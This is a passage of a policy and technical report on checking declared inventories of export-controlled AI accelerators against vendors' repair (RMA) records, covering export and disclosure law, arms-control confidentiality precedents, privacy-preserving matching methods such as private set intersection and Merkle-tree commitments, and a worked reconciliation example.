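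The November rule also reaches some chips that are already installed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license to provide companies headquartered in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. Data centers already doing this have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS could use those licenses to request repair records for existing fleets, though most data centers will never apply for one.

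The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would go further by requiring location verification for export-controlled accelerators. As introduced, it would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require license holders to supply the information. Its reporting rule is more useful for warranty checks, because exporters would have to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. An RMA request from the wrong country would surely count, so a vendor could no longer refuse the repair without reporting the request.

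In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still listed location checks based on signal delay among the methods not yet in use for export controls, so the bill's main mandate was evidently not in force by then. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Carmakers' warranty claims

The TREAD Act has required US carmakers to report warranty claims to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for more than twenty years. Congress passed it in autumn 2000, after Firestone recalled millions of tires that August. The tires were losing their treads, often on Ford Explorers, and causing fatal rollovers. Firestone's own claims files showed a pattern of failures. Ford had begun replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia and neighboring countries in 1999, but did not tell NHTSA because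 no law required it to.

NHTSA's regulations under the act, in part 579 of its rules, require larger carmakers to report every quarter the number of warranty claims for each model and model year, sorted by the system that failed, such as steering or brakes. The count includes claims that the company paid out of goodwill after the warranty had expired. Carmakers must also submit reports of deaths and injuries, consumer complaints and dealers' field reports. A manufacturer must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding on a safety campaign abroad for a vehicle substantially similar to one it sells in the United States, a requirement that would have covered Ford's tire replacements.

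NHTSA uses these counts to find defective components. It needs to see that one model has far more brake claims than others, so it does not ask who owned each car. A verifier checking a declaration wants to find a particular accelerator. It could use counts for statistical checks, but it would need a serial number and a company name to find a mismatch. A chip law would therefore have to require much more sensitive data than the car law does.

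Even counts of warranty claims led to years of litigation. In 2003 NHTSA decided to treat all warranty claim data as confidential, without making companies justify secrecy each time. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, arguing that the public should be able to use the data to look for defects. In 2006 a federal district court in Washington held that NHTSA had the authority to do this but had not given the public proper notice.

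The Rubber Manufacturers Association, the tire makers' trade group, wanted even more secrecy and argued that the TREAD Act itself barred disclosure of early-warning data under the Freedom of Information Act. The district court disagreed, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 2008. By then NHTSA had followed the proper notice process and adopted a new rule that again kept warranty claims confidential. The agency reasoned that competitors could exploit the data, and that companies might collect less information or make fewer goodwill repairs if the data became public. The new rule also protected the last six characters of vehicle identification numbers in death and injury reports, because the full number could be used to identify the owner.

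A chip vendor could argue more forcefully than a carmaker that disclosing its records would help competitors, because a cloud company's return merchandise authorizations (RMAs) could reveal how many accelerators it runs and where, while brake claims reveal something about a carmaker's brakes. When Congress passed the TREAD Act, it left a dispute about secrecy for the courts to settle. Lawmakers writing a chip law would do better to settle it in the statute.

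The other lesson is that a legal duty to send warranty data is not enough, and someone has to audit the vendor. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million in civil penalties, then a record. Half was for failing to report 1,729 deaths and injuries between 2003 and 2014, and half was for failing to report certain warranty claims over the same period. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that year that NHTSA did too little to verify that carmakers' early-warning data was complete. An auditor could, for example, choose a few hundred RMAs from the vendor's warehouse and check that they appear in the reports.

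### Treaties that use exporters' records

Iraq's secret nuclear program persuaded the IAEA's members that inspectors needed more than a state's own account of its nuclear material. One result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. More than 140 states now have an additional protocol in force.

Under article 2 of the protocol, a state reports each export of equipment on an agreed list, including reactor parts and centrifuge components. The state gives the item's identity and quantity, the date of export and where the buyer intends to use it. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The IAEA can also ask the importing state to confirm the report, and that state has 60 days to answer. A treaty on AI chips could copy this almost word for word, substituting accelerators for centrifuge parts.

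A chip treaty would have to require reports of repairs as well as exports. Reports under the protocol give the intended place of use at the time of export, so they go out of date just as shipment records do. Adding return authorizations (RMAs) to the quarterly report would give the verifier records from later dates, but it would make the report much longer.

A treaty binds states, so each state must pass a law to bind its companies. For the Additional Protocol, the US Commerce Department collects reports from American companies and is now renewing the forms, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. Under the regulations that implement the chemical weapons treaty, US companies must let BIS or another competent agency inspect and copy any record relating to compliance, and must provide staff who can find and read the records (CustomsMobile,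 *Inspection of records*). Both sets of rules cover domestic facilities, so they are a better model for American data centers than the EAR.

### China's and Europe's limits on disclosure

One country can order a vendor to hand over a record that another country forbids it to release. The clearest prohibition is article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business license.

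BIS's enforcement office is clearly a foreign law-enforcement body. An international inspectorate might not count as one, and a private auditor might not either, unless it works for BIS. A careful company would still ask for approval before giving either of them records. China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, applies no matter who asks. If a military laboratory owns 3,000 Huawei accelerators, that fact may be secret, in which case Huawei could not reveal it even to a friendly auditor.

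If China joined an agreement, most of this conflict could disappear. Article 36 provides for Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties that China has signed, and they could approve the transfers. But if the authorities collected Huawei's repair records and passed them on, the verifier would be checking China's declaration against records that the Chinese government had handled. That would greatly weaken the main advantage of vendor records, which is that the declarer did not write them. The same objection applies to American records that the US government passes on.

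Financial regulators have faced a similar problem. For more than a decade, China kept the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, from fully inspecting Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. A 2020 US law threatened those companies with delisting. In August 2022 the two sides agreed that the American inspectors could choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete work papers and interview staff. That December the board announced that it had full access. A chip verifier should ask for the same rights, above all to choose which serial numbers to check and to read the original database. It would also need a threat comparable to delisting.

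European law is easier to comply with. The General Data Protection Regulation protects only data about people, so it generally doesn't cover a company name, a serial number or a repair date. It does cover the engineer's name and email address on a support ticket, and it limits sending such data to international organizations as well as foreign countries. A vendor can remove those fields before handing over the rest of the record. Diagnostic logs need more care because they can contain user names and network addresses.

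The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws. The list covers US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but not US chip controls. France's 1968 blocking law is a bigger obstacle because it makes it a crime to give foreign authorities economic or technical documents for use as evidence in their proceedings, except through channels such as treaties. A French reseller that received a BIS request would probably consult its lawyers and the French government before searching its RMA log.

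### A Taiwanese server in Malaysia

Suppose a US chipmaker sold eight modules to a Taiwanese server builder in 2025. The builder assembled them into a server and sold it to a Malaysian cloud company. In December 2026 one module fails, and the builder replaces it. An international verifier, not yet backed by a treaty, wants to check the Malaysian company's declaration of its AI chips.

The Malaysian company can hand over its own inventory, RMA emails and delivery notes. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act requires care with employees' details, and the builder may have marked its prices confidential, but neither should stop the company from sharing serial numbers. However, the company would be supplying the evidence used to check its own declaration.

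A better arrangement would be for the cloud company to sign a release and the builder to send its RMA record for that account straight to the verifier. Financial auditors confirm bank balances in a similar way, with the client authorizing its bank to reply directly to the auditor. The release would normally allow the builder to send the old and new serial numbers, the delivery address and the date of return. Without it, the builder would be taking a risk, because Taiwan's criminal code punishes people who disclose, without good reason, commercial secrets that they have a contractual duty to keep.

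The chipmaker can provide fewer records. Its customer was the builder, so it would want the builder's consent before confirming the eight serial numbers and the builder's later claim for the faulty chip. If the Malaysian company had opened a diagnostic case directly with the chipmaker, the chipmaker could release that file too.

A declarer's consent covers only its own records. Suppose the Malaysian company secretly sold the server, and a company in another country has since asked the builder to repair it. That RMA is in the other company's account, so the Malaysian company can't release it. The builder may be free to report that the Malaysian company's account contains no such repair, but not to identify who made the claim. Consent therefore helps the verifier much more with clerical errors, such as a forgotten spreadsheet update, than with diversion. Methods that let two parties compare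 lists without revealing the rest of their contents could flag the serial number, but getting the other company's name would still require legal authority.

BIS can demand the chipmaker's records in the United States and enforce a subpoena in court. It can also demand records from the Taiwanese builder if the EAR require the builder to keep them, which they generally do for shipments of controlled accelerators from Taiwan to Malaysia. BIS can fine foreign companies without going to court, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, but a server builder probably fears losing its supply of American chips more than a fine. Taiwan can also investigate on its own. In August, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 Nvidia B300 servers had entered China, EconoTimes reports.

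BIS could use the builder's file to open its own investigation, but it could not simply forward the file to an international verifier. The US export-control statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars Commerce from publicly releasing information from license applications unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. A separate criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authorization. Congress would have to authorize the transfer, presumably in the law that implemented the agreement.

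The replacement is also subject to the November rule. If the cloud company has no American parent, the builder needs a license to send a new module to Malaysia, unless the replacement-parts exception applies. BIS could require the builder to report the repair as a condition of that license. It could not attach such a condition to the other seven modules, because the original sale in 2025 needed no license.

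Sending the faulty module back to Taiwan creates another record. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance US-origin AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. A returned module presumably counts as an export, so the Malaysian government should have a file on it that neither the buyer nor the builder wrote. The notice period would also make a 10-day return deadline like Nvidia's impossible to meet, so a verifier should not treat a late return from Malaysia as suspicious.

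A treaty would settle most of these questions for the United States and Malaysia, but not for Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations and could not join the treaty in the ordinary way. The IAEA has dealt with this problem since 1971 through a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, under which its inspectors still monitor Taiwan's nuclear material. An AI agreement would need something similar, because so many of the assembly and repair records are in Taiwan.

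## Sharing records without exposing customers

A vendor that is legally free to share its repair records may still refuse, because the records describe its customers' businesses as well as their chips. The verifier needs only a few facts about particular serial numbers, so any sharing arrangement has to specify who can see the rest of the records.

### What a leak would reveal

Suppose a cloud company returned 300 accelerators last year. The delivery addresses in the vendor's return records would let a rival map the company's data centers, including any it hasn't announced. The dates would suggest when each site opened, and the part numbers would show which chips the company runs. A rival who knew roughly how often such chips fail could also estimate the size of its fleet. If the customer were a military laboratory, foreign intelligence services would want the same records.

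A bulk leak would also hurt the vendor. It would reveal each model's failure rate, which competitors could quote to customers and investors could trade on. It would also show who the vendor's customers are and which of them have had the most problems. Carmakers and tire makers fought for years over whether much less detailed warranty data should be secret.

Diagnostic logs can expose more than the rest of the file. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi describes commands that return a host name, list the programs running on a GPU, and track the resources each program uses. Host names and network addresses help an intruder navigate a data center's network, and driver versions show which known flaws the owner hasn't fixed. The tool can also write an encrypted debug log for Nvidia's engineers, which the customer presumably can't read or edit before sending.

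The vendor can delete personal data, such as an engineer's email address. Host names, network addresses and software versions are security-sensitive and should stay with the vendor unless someone is investigating a particular machine. Trade secrets are harder to protect. Serial numbers, company names and dates reveal fleet sizes, customer lists and failure rates, but the verifier needs these details, so the vendor can't delete them without making the records useless. It can only limit who sees the records and how many they see.

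Governments have accepted more sensitive disclosures than these. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. He concludes that secrecy about data-center locations should be manageable. That seems right for states, but a cloud company worries about competitors, which may be in the same city and may hire the verifier's staff.

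### Six fields

The smallest useful record probably has six fields: the module's serial number, the serial number of any replacement, a code for the company that made the request, the type of event, the date, and the country of delivery. The event could be a registration, an approved RMA, the receipt of a faulty unit, or an invoice or waiver for one the customer never returned. In the earlier example, the record might show that company C17 returned module 1001 on October 6, 2026, and received module 2050 in Malaysia.

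The vendor would keep the list that links customer codes to names. A verifier checking one company's declaration needs that company's code, but doesn't need to know who made the other requests.

Each field the vendor leaves out protects someone and costs the verifier something.

| Field left out | Main risk if it leaked | What the verifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Exposes the customer and the vendor's customer list | The identity of whoever has a diverted chip, until it gets legal authority to ask |
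| Street address | Reveals the customer's sites | Moves between sites in the same country |
| Fault and test results | Reveals the vendor's failure rates by cause | Evidence that the module was running shortly before its return |
| Diagnostic logs | Reveal the customer's network and software | The serial numbers of healthy modules in the same server |
| Server and baseboard serial numbers | Reveal how the customer configures its machines | The ability to check a declaration that lists servers |
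| Contact person | Exposes an employee | Someone to interview |
| Price and contract terms | Reveal what the customer negotiated | Very little |

The logs are the most serious omission, because they cover so many modules that never break. The vendor could recover most of the logs' value by extracting only the serial numbers.

A verifier that counted GPUs only by serial number could mistake two for one, because several GPUs on one board might share a board serial number, according to Nvidia's manual. The manual recommends identifying a GPU by its UUID, a much longer identifier, or by its position in the machine. But labels and shipping papers carry serial numbers, and Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* tells support staff that the serial number is easier to search for in any environment. It makes sense to match on serial numbers and add the UUID only for boards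 where the numbers are ambiguous.

### An auditor at the vendor's office

The least technical way to share these fields is to let an auditor examine them at the vendor's office. The auditor brings the declaration and uses a terminal with read-only access to the RMA database to look up the declared serial numbers. The auditor reports any mismatches to the verifier and takes no other data away. Keeping the records on site also helps in countries that restrict the export of data.

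The IAEA's model safeguards agreement similarly lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can come back and examine it again.

The verifier learns only about the mismatches, and the declaring company learns nothing unless the verifier asks it to explain one. The auditor can see whatever is on the screen, so the vendor and its customers have to trust the auditor to keep it confidential. The vendor may learn more than the company would like, because the vendor's database probably logs every query, and anyone who read that log would have the company's declaration. The auditor could mix in serial numbers from outside the declaration as decoys, but would then see the records of uninvolved customers.

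A better solution is to compare the records with the declaration on an offline computer. The vendor loads the six fields for every unit it has serviced, the auditor loads the declaration, and a program that both sides have inspected prints the mismatches. Then they destroy the drive together. This way, the auditor sees the mismatches without browsing the records, and the vendor doesn't see the queries.

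A dishonest vendor could load a copy of the database with some records removed. The auditor's best defense is to collect some real return merchandise authorizations (RMAs) from customers' own paperwork beforehand and check that they appear in the database. A dishonest declarer could list modules it has already sold, and the auditor would catch only those that a later holder had sent for repair.

### A third party with both lists

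A verifier dealing with ten vendors would need ten of these visits, and might still miss a module that one vendor shipped and another repaired. An independent body could instead collect the declaration from the company and the six fields from every vendor, match them on its own computers, and send the verifier the mismatches. The vendors and the company would never see each other's lists.

Everyone would have to trust this body with all their records, and spies would want to break into it. But using it would make lying harder. A company that leaves 500 modules off its declaration knows which of them it has sent for repair, but not which ones a later holder has sent in. A vendor that deletes records to protect a customer doesn't know which serial numbers the customer declared, unless the two collude.

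Arms control agencies already protect confidential data, and their rules are a good starting point. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects declarations about chemical plants, many of them privately owned, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, the OPCW must request no more information than it needs and show it only to staff who need to know. It must store the data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant, as far as verification allows. It must also notify a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

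Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, a special commission considers disputes between a member state and the OPCW over breaches of confidentiality. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its own staff, so a company that lost a trade secret would have to seek compensation elsewhere. The US Congress responded in 1998 by letting American companies sue the US government for harm caused by inspections. The Senate had already ratified the convention on the condition that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. That condition protects chemical companies but limits where inspectors can have samples tested, and chip vendors would probably lobby for something like it.

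The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not share what it learns with other states or organizations, though it may report limited information to its Board of Governors. The Additional Protocol adds a strict confidentiality regime, which the Board approves and periodically reviews.

These rules have not prevented leaks or accusations of leaks. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of Wi-Fi hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. In 2019 someone leaked an internal OPCW engineering assessment that contradicted the agency's official report on a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The OPCW's investigators concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. The insiders in the Douma case thought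 their agency had reached the wrong conclusion. They were not after a company's secrets, and no background check would have predicted their disagreement.

Iran barred two IAEA inspectors in 2010, accusing them of false reporting and of disclosing information too early, and the agency defended them. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel, and Iran suspended cooperation the following month. Iran has not publicly proved the accusation, but a state that wants to stop cooperating can use even a suspected leak as an excuse. Holding less data would give an agency's critics fewer such excuses.

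The most damaging case involved UNSCOM, the commission that had caught Iraq over its growth medium. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC at the end of that year. UNSCOM had borrowed much of its staff from governments, while UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees. A body holding the repair records of several countries' chips should also employ its own staff, not borrow them from governments.

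### Why hashing does not hide a serial number

Engineers often suggest hashing for this problem. A hash function turns any message into a short code, and the same message always gives the same code. The vendor and the company could each hash their serial numbers and send the codes to the verifier, which would look for codes on both lists.

An attacker can recover a short message from its hash by hashing every possible message until one matches. Scher and Thiergart write in their glossary that nobody can reverse-engineer the original message from its hash, but this is true only of long, unpredictable messages. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) state explicitly in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that the values must come from a random distribution with high entropy, meaning that they are very hard to guess.

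Serial numbers are easy to guess. Every GPU serial number in Nvidia's October 2023 guide has 13 digits, so there are at most 10^13 possibilities. One high-end gaming GPU can compute about 10^10 hashes a second with SHA-256, a standard hash function. It would need about 17 minutes to hash every possible serial number and decode both lists.

In practice the attacker would need less time, because the digits aren't random. In the guide's sample output from a system with three GPUs, two of the serial numbers are 1560220011008 and 1560220012233, which differ only in the last four digits. An attacker who knew one would have only 10,000 candidates to try for the other. The fourth to seventh digits in the guide's examples also look like a week and a year, so 0220 would mean the second week of 2020. Nvidia doesn't explain the format, and one example appears beside a production date that doesn't fit.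 But if the guess is right, those four digits have only about 260 possible values over five years of production, and the full search takes 26 seconds.

Adding a long secret random number to each serial number before hashing would stop the search. But the vendor and the company would add different random numbers, so they would get different codes for the same module and couldn't compare their records.

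Keyed hashing prevents a third party from working out serial numbers by hashing guesses. The vendor and the company agree on one secret key, mix it into every hash, and send the results to the third party, which doesn't have the key. Identical serial numbers still produce identical codes, so the third party can match them. With a 128-bit key, trying every key at 10^10 a second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

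The key doesn't protect the vendor and the company from each other, since both have it. If the vendor got the company's codes, it could decode them in 17 minutes, or almost instantly by first trying the serial numbers it had shipped. If either side gave the third party the key, the third party could read both lists. With keyed hashing, people don't have to trust the third party to keep the serial numbers safe from hackers, because it doesn't have them, but they do have to trust it not to collude with anyone who has the key. The vendor and the company should also change the key for each comparison, or the third party could follow individual modules from year to year.

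### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find out which entries their lists share, without a third party and without showing each other the rest. An older version is the easiest to follow. The verifier has the declaration and the vendor has its repair records. The verifier picks a secret number *a*, and the vendor picks another, *b*.

1. The verifier converts each declared serial number *x* into a large number H(*x*) by a public rule, raises it to the power *a*, and sends the result to the vendor.
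2. The vendor raises each of these to the power *b* and sends them back in the same order. The verifier now has H(*x*)^*ab* for every declared module.
3. The vendor converts each serial number *y* in its own list in the same way, raises it to the power *b*, shuffles the results and sends them over.
4. The verifier raises those to the power *a*, which gives H(*y*)^*ab*. Any value that appears in both sets belongs to a module on both lists.

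The two powers can be applied in either order, so the same serial number always ends up as the same value. The verifier can't test guesses about the vendor's other entries because it doesn't know *b*, and the vendor can't test guesses about the declaration because it doesn't know *a*. In effect, they share a keyed hash whose key neither of them knows. The scheme works as long as nobody can recover *a* or *b* from the numbers exchanged.

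Modern protocols use faster operations, so speed is no longer an obstacle. *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests several on an ordinary laptop. With about a million entries on each side and a fast local connection, the paper's own protocol took less than a second, and the best earlier type took slightly more than one. With nearly 17 million entries, probably more accelerators than any one company owns, the paper's protocol took about 15 seconds and the earlier type took 22 to 25. Over a slow connection of 10 megabits a second, the larger comparison took between six and nine minutes.

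For the comparison with the declaration, the vendor should list only the modules for which someone other than the declarer has requested service since the declaration date. If the list included all of the vendor's service records, most matches would be innocent repairs. The filtered list and the declaration should have no modules in common, so every match needs an explanation, and the verifier learns nothing about customers whose modules don't match.

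A second comparison could detect undeclared modules. The vendor lists the replacements it has sent to the company and not received back, all of which should be in the company's declaration. Some protocols for comparing the list with the declaration reveal only the number of matches. If the vendor lists 400 replacements and 388 match, the verifier knows that 12 are missing from the declaration without learning their serial numbers. It can then ask the company about the missing 12.

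Each side normally learns the length of the other's list. The length of the declared list is the size of the fleet, which the verifier already knows but the vendor may not. The verifier can hide it by padding the list with made-up entries that match nothing.

A verifier could also cheat by padding the list with plausible serial numbers to find out which modules other companies have sent for repair. Neighboring serial numbers can differ only in their last four digits, so a list of 17 million entries could cover every module in about 1,700 groups of 10,000. The protocol would still run correctly, and the vendor would see only scrambled numbers.

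Limiting the length of the list helps, but a dishonest party may be able to get around the limit. In *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, Han, Kim and colleagues found practical attacks on leading protocols that let such a party test more entries than earlier security proofs had allowed. Ling and colleagues adopt a countermeasure from this paper, a fresh random value that stops the attacker from preparing in advance. They reject a further proposal, a time limit on the exchange, because nobody can choose a limit that works in practice.

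Revealing only a count isn't safe either if the verifier can repeat the comparison, because it could remove one serial number, run the protocol again and see whether the count fell. Falzon and Tang, in *Learning from Functionality Outputs*, describe four practical attacks of this general kind on Google's Private Join and Compute, which calculates totals over matching entries. Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Output*, extend such attacks to other protocols and warn that limiting the number of queries and checking the inputs may not be enough. Some of their attacks reveal part of the other party's records in a single run. The attacker follows every step of the protocol and cheats only in choosing what to enter, so a security proof for the protocol doesn't rule out these attacks.

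The vendor can also cheat by leaving a favored customer's modules off its list. The verifier would then see no match, just as it would if the customer were honest. An auditor would be harder to fool, because they look at the database and might notice a gap in the RMA numbers.

Repair records can also stay sensitive for a long time. Someone could store the messages from today's comparison and decode them later with a quantum computer. *Post-Quantum Private Set Intersection with Ultra-Efficient Online Performance* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol designed to withstand this, although it requires heavy communication in advance when the lists are very large. A defense ministry would probably care if someone learned in 2040 which GPUs it had in 2026, though a cloud company may not.

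### Commitments opened on challenge

The remaining approach uses cryptographic commitments instead of comparing lists. The vendor seals its records now and opens individual records later, when the verifier challenges it. In the simplest form of commitment, the vendor adds a long random number to a record, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the record from the hash. To open the commitment, the vendor reveals the record and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the published hash.

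Philippe and colleagues designed a system of this kind for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites at the start of talks, and North Korea feared the declaration would serve as a target list if the talks failed. Under their proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole declaration at once and reveal it site by site as the talks progressed.

The declarer puts a hash of each record at the bottom of a Merkle tree. Each pair of neighboring hashes is hashed together to make the one above, up to a single hash at the top, the root. Changing any record would change the root, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper. To open one record, the declarer reveals it along with the neighboring hash at each level below the root. For a vendor with a million repair records, that would mean 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

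Philippe and colleagues also needed a way to prove that a site was not in the declaration. They divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and give each point its own place in the tree. They expect only 100 to 200 points to list a site, and the others hold a commitment to an empty entry. If American intelligence suspects a particular place, the United States sends the coordinates, and North Korea opens the entry for that point. If the entry lists a site, both sides wait for the scheduled inspection. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection there, so it takes a risk with every site it leaves out.

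A vendor could similarly give each serial number a place in the tree. The verifier would name a serial number, and the vendor would either open its repair record or prove that the tree contains none. The map needs 18 levels, but 13-digit serial numbers would need 44, and that tree would have far too many empty places to store. Philippe and colleagues mention other data structures that don't store empty places.

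The verifier learns only about the serial numbers it names. The vendor sees which ones those are and might tip off a customer under investigation, so the verifier should include some chosen at random. The declaring company learns nothing from the vendor's answers. The verifier has to trust that the vendor's records were complete and true when the vendor sealed them. But once the vendor has published the root, it can't delete an RMA undetected after hearing that a customer is under investigation.

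The declaring company should commit to its list of chips too, before the vendor opens any records, so that it can't adjust the list afterward as Iraq apparently adjusted its figures. It can make a binding commitment without revealing the list. Philippe and colleagues also put a random number from the inspectors into each commitment, which proves that the declarer made it after receiving that number.

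*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system closer to a repair log. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries that records every move, repair and replacement of parts such as batteries. Each entry contains the date, location, status, parts, operation and staff, and a link to the previous entry. The owner commits to each field separately, so it can open the operation and the date, for example, while keeping the location sealed. Until the owner opens the links, an outsider can't tell which entries belong to the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are.

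An RMA fits this format well. If challenged about module 1001, the vendor could reveal the event, the date and the replacement's serial number. It would reveal the country only if the verifier had a reason to ask, and might never reveal the street address. A verifier following the link from 1001 to its replacement, 2050, would learn one module's history and nothing about the rest of the customer's fleet.

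Each passport entry also comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules, which doesn't reveal what the entry says. In Perry and Zhukov's prototype, each proof takes the owner about 37 minutes to compute, so a vendor with 10,000 entries a day would need around 260 machines running constantly. They say that a hash function designed for such proofs would make the proofs much faster to compute. A repair log can probably use plain commitments without proofs, because a commitment takes only about a sixth of a second and the verifier can check the rules when it opens a record.

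Perry and Zhukov hash everything twice, once with an American standard and once with a Russian one, so that the commitment holds if either is sound. An agreement with China could pair the American standard with China's SM3. Philippe and colleagues suggest similar combinations and recommend making new commitments if doubts arise about an old hash function, which is good advice for any agreement meant to last decades.

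Commitments can also fix the main weakness of private set intersection: either side can enter a false list. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes how to protect the integrity of the lists with Merkle trees. The vendor and the company would first publish their Merkle roots and then compare only the lists they had committed to, so neither could add guessed serial numbers or remove inconvenient ones just before the comparison. When a match appeared, the vendor would open that one record. Monthly checks could use the software that Liu, Miao and colleagues published with *Updatable Private Set Intersection from Symmetric-Key Techniques* (2026), which compares lists again as they change.

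For a national regulator, an auditor with an offline computer is probably still the better choice. Companies already understand audits, the software is simple, and the vendor could publish a monthly root at almost no cost. Private set intersection is worth the extra trouble when the two sides can't agree on an auditor, which might well happen between the United States and China.

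## Matching vendor records to a declared inventory

Nobody seems to have published a method for matching vendor records to a declared inventory of AI chips, so the steps here borrow from how financial auditors check a company's stock. Most of the work comes before the comparison, because a vendor and a data center describe the same hardware differently and update their records on different days.

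### Preparing the lists

The verifier first sets a cut-off date. The holder declares what it had at the end of that day, and the vendor supplies its records up to the same moment. December 31 would suit many of Nvidia's customers, because those with Enterprise Solution Support already prepare their True-Up inventory then. The vendor should wait about six weeks after the cut-off before extracting its records, because its warehouse may not log a module returned in December until January.

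Before seeing any vendor data, the holder should sign both its declaration and a register of every module it has sold or scrapped. Otherwise, it could learn which serial numbers are missing from the declaration and fake invoices to account for them.

Then someone has to put the identifiers into one format. Excel drops leading zeros from serial numbers and displays a 13-digit number such as 1560220011008 as 1.56022E+12. If an employee saves that sheet as plain text, the last digits are lost, and hundreds of modules from the same batch can end up with the same number. Both sides should store serial numbers as text, without spaces or hyphens, and write dates with the year first.

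Company names also make matching difficult. The vendor may have one holder on file as three subsidiaries and a purchasing agent, so the holder should list every account through which it buys hardware or gets support. The verifier can look for forgotten accounts by searching the vendor's files for the delivery addresses used by the listed ones.

If the vendor's file lists servers and the declaration lists modules, the verifier uses the assembly record to replace each server's row with one row per module, so an eight-GPU server becomes eight rows. The verifier should keep the server's number in each row so that it can later check whether several missing modules came from the same server.

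Next, the verifier updates the vendor's list by applying each RMA as a pair, removing the old serial number and adding the new one. In the earlier example, the list gains 2050, and it loses 1001 once the vendor has logged its return. The verifier has to apply the pairs in date order because replacements fail too. If 2050 later breaks and the vendor sends 3300, a program that processed the later RMA first would look for 2050 in a list that didn't contain it yet. Date order also handles refurbished modules, which can leave one customer in March and lawfully reach another in July.

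### Two valid serial numbers for one slot

During an advance replacement, the serial numbers of the faulty module and its replacement both belong in the declaration for a while. Suppose Nvidia approves a return on December 21 and the new module arrives on December 24. The customer has 10 days to hand the faulty one to a carrier, so both may be in the building on December 31. If so, a correct declaration for that date lists both and marks the old module as faulty and awaiting return.

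When a vendor requires the faulty part back before it ships a replacement, the slot may be empty for a week or two, and neither part's serial number belongs in the declaration during that time.

The verifier needs a grace period in which to wait for proof of return before it asks questions. Thirty days from the replacement's arrival seems about right for a return within one country. That allows 10 days for the customer to ship the module, perhaps two weeks for transport, and a few days for the vendor's warehouse to log it. A return that needs an export permit takes longer, and Malaysia's 30-day notice would extend the period to 60 days. Customers that send faulty modules back in batches could negotiate more time if they give the verifier a list of the modules awaiting return.

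The grace period should let holders return faulty modules late, but not leave them off the declaration. Otherwise, a long grace period would let holders hide many modules. A holder that replaces 600 modules a year could have about 50 waiting to go back at any moment under a 30-day period, about 100 under a 60-day period, and nearly 300 under a 180-day period. Some of these might still work, since customers often return parts that turn out to have no fault.

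If the period ends without a receipt, the verifier should assume that the holder still has the module.

### A worked inventory

Suppose a holder declares 20,000 accelerators and the vendor's records, updated for all replacements, list 20,600 under that holder. The two lists share 19,850 serial numbers. Another 150 appear only in the declaration, and 750 appear only in the vendor's records.

Comparing totals would have shown a difference of 600 and hidden most of the 900 mismatches. A holder could also have easily made the totals agree by adding 600 invented serial numbers.

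The verifier can clear up most of the mismatches in four steps.

| Step | Declared | Vendor's list | On both | Declaration only | Vendor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 20,000 | 20,600 | 19,850 | 150 | 750 |
| Correct 10 typing errors | 20,000 | 20,600 | 19,860 | 140 | 740 |
| Swap 140 returned modules for their replacements | 20,000 | 20,600 | 20,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Take 400 documented resales off the vendor's list | 20,000 | 20,200 | 20,000 | 0 | 200 |
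| Add 150 spares and modules in transit to the declaration | 20,150 | 20,200 | 20,150 | 0 | 50 |

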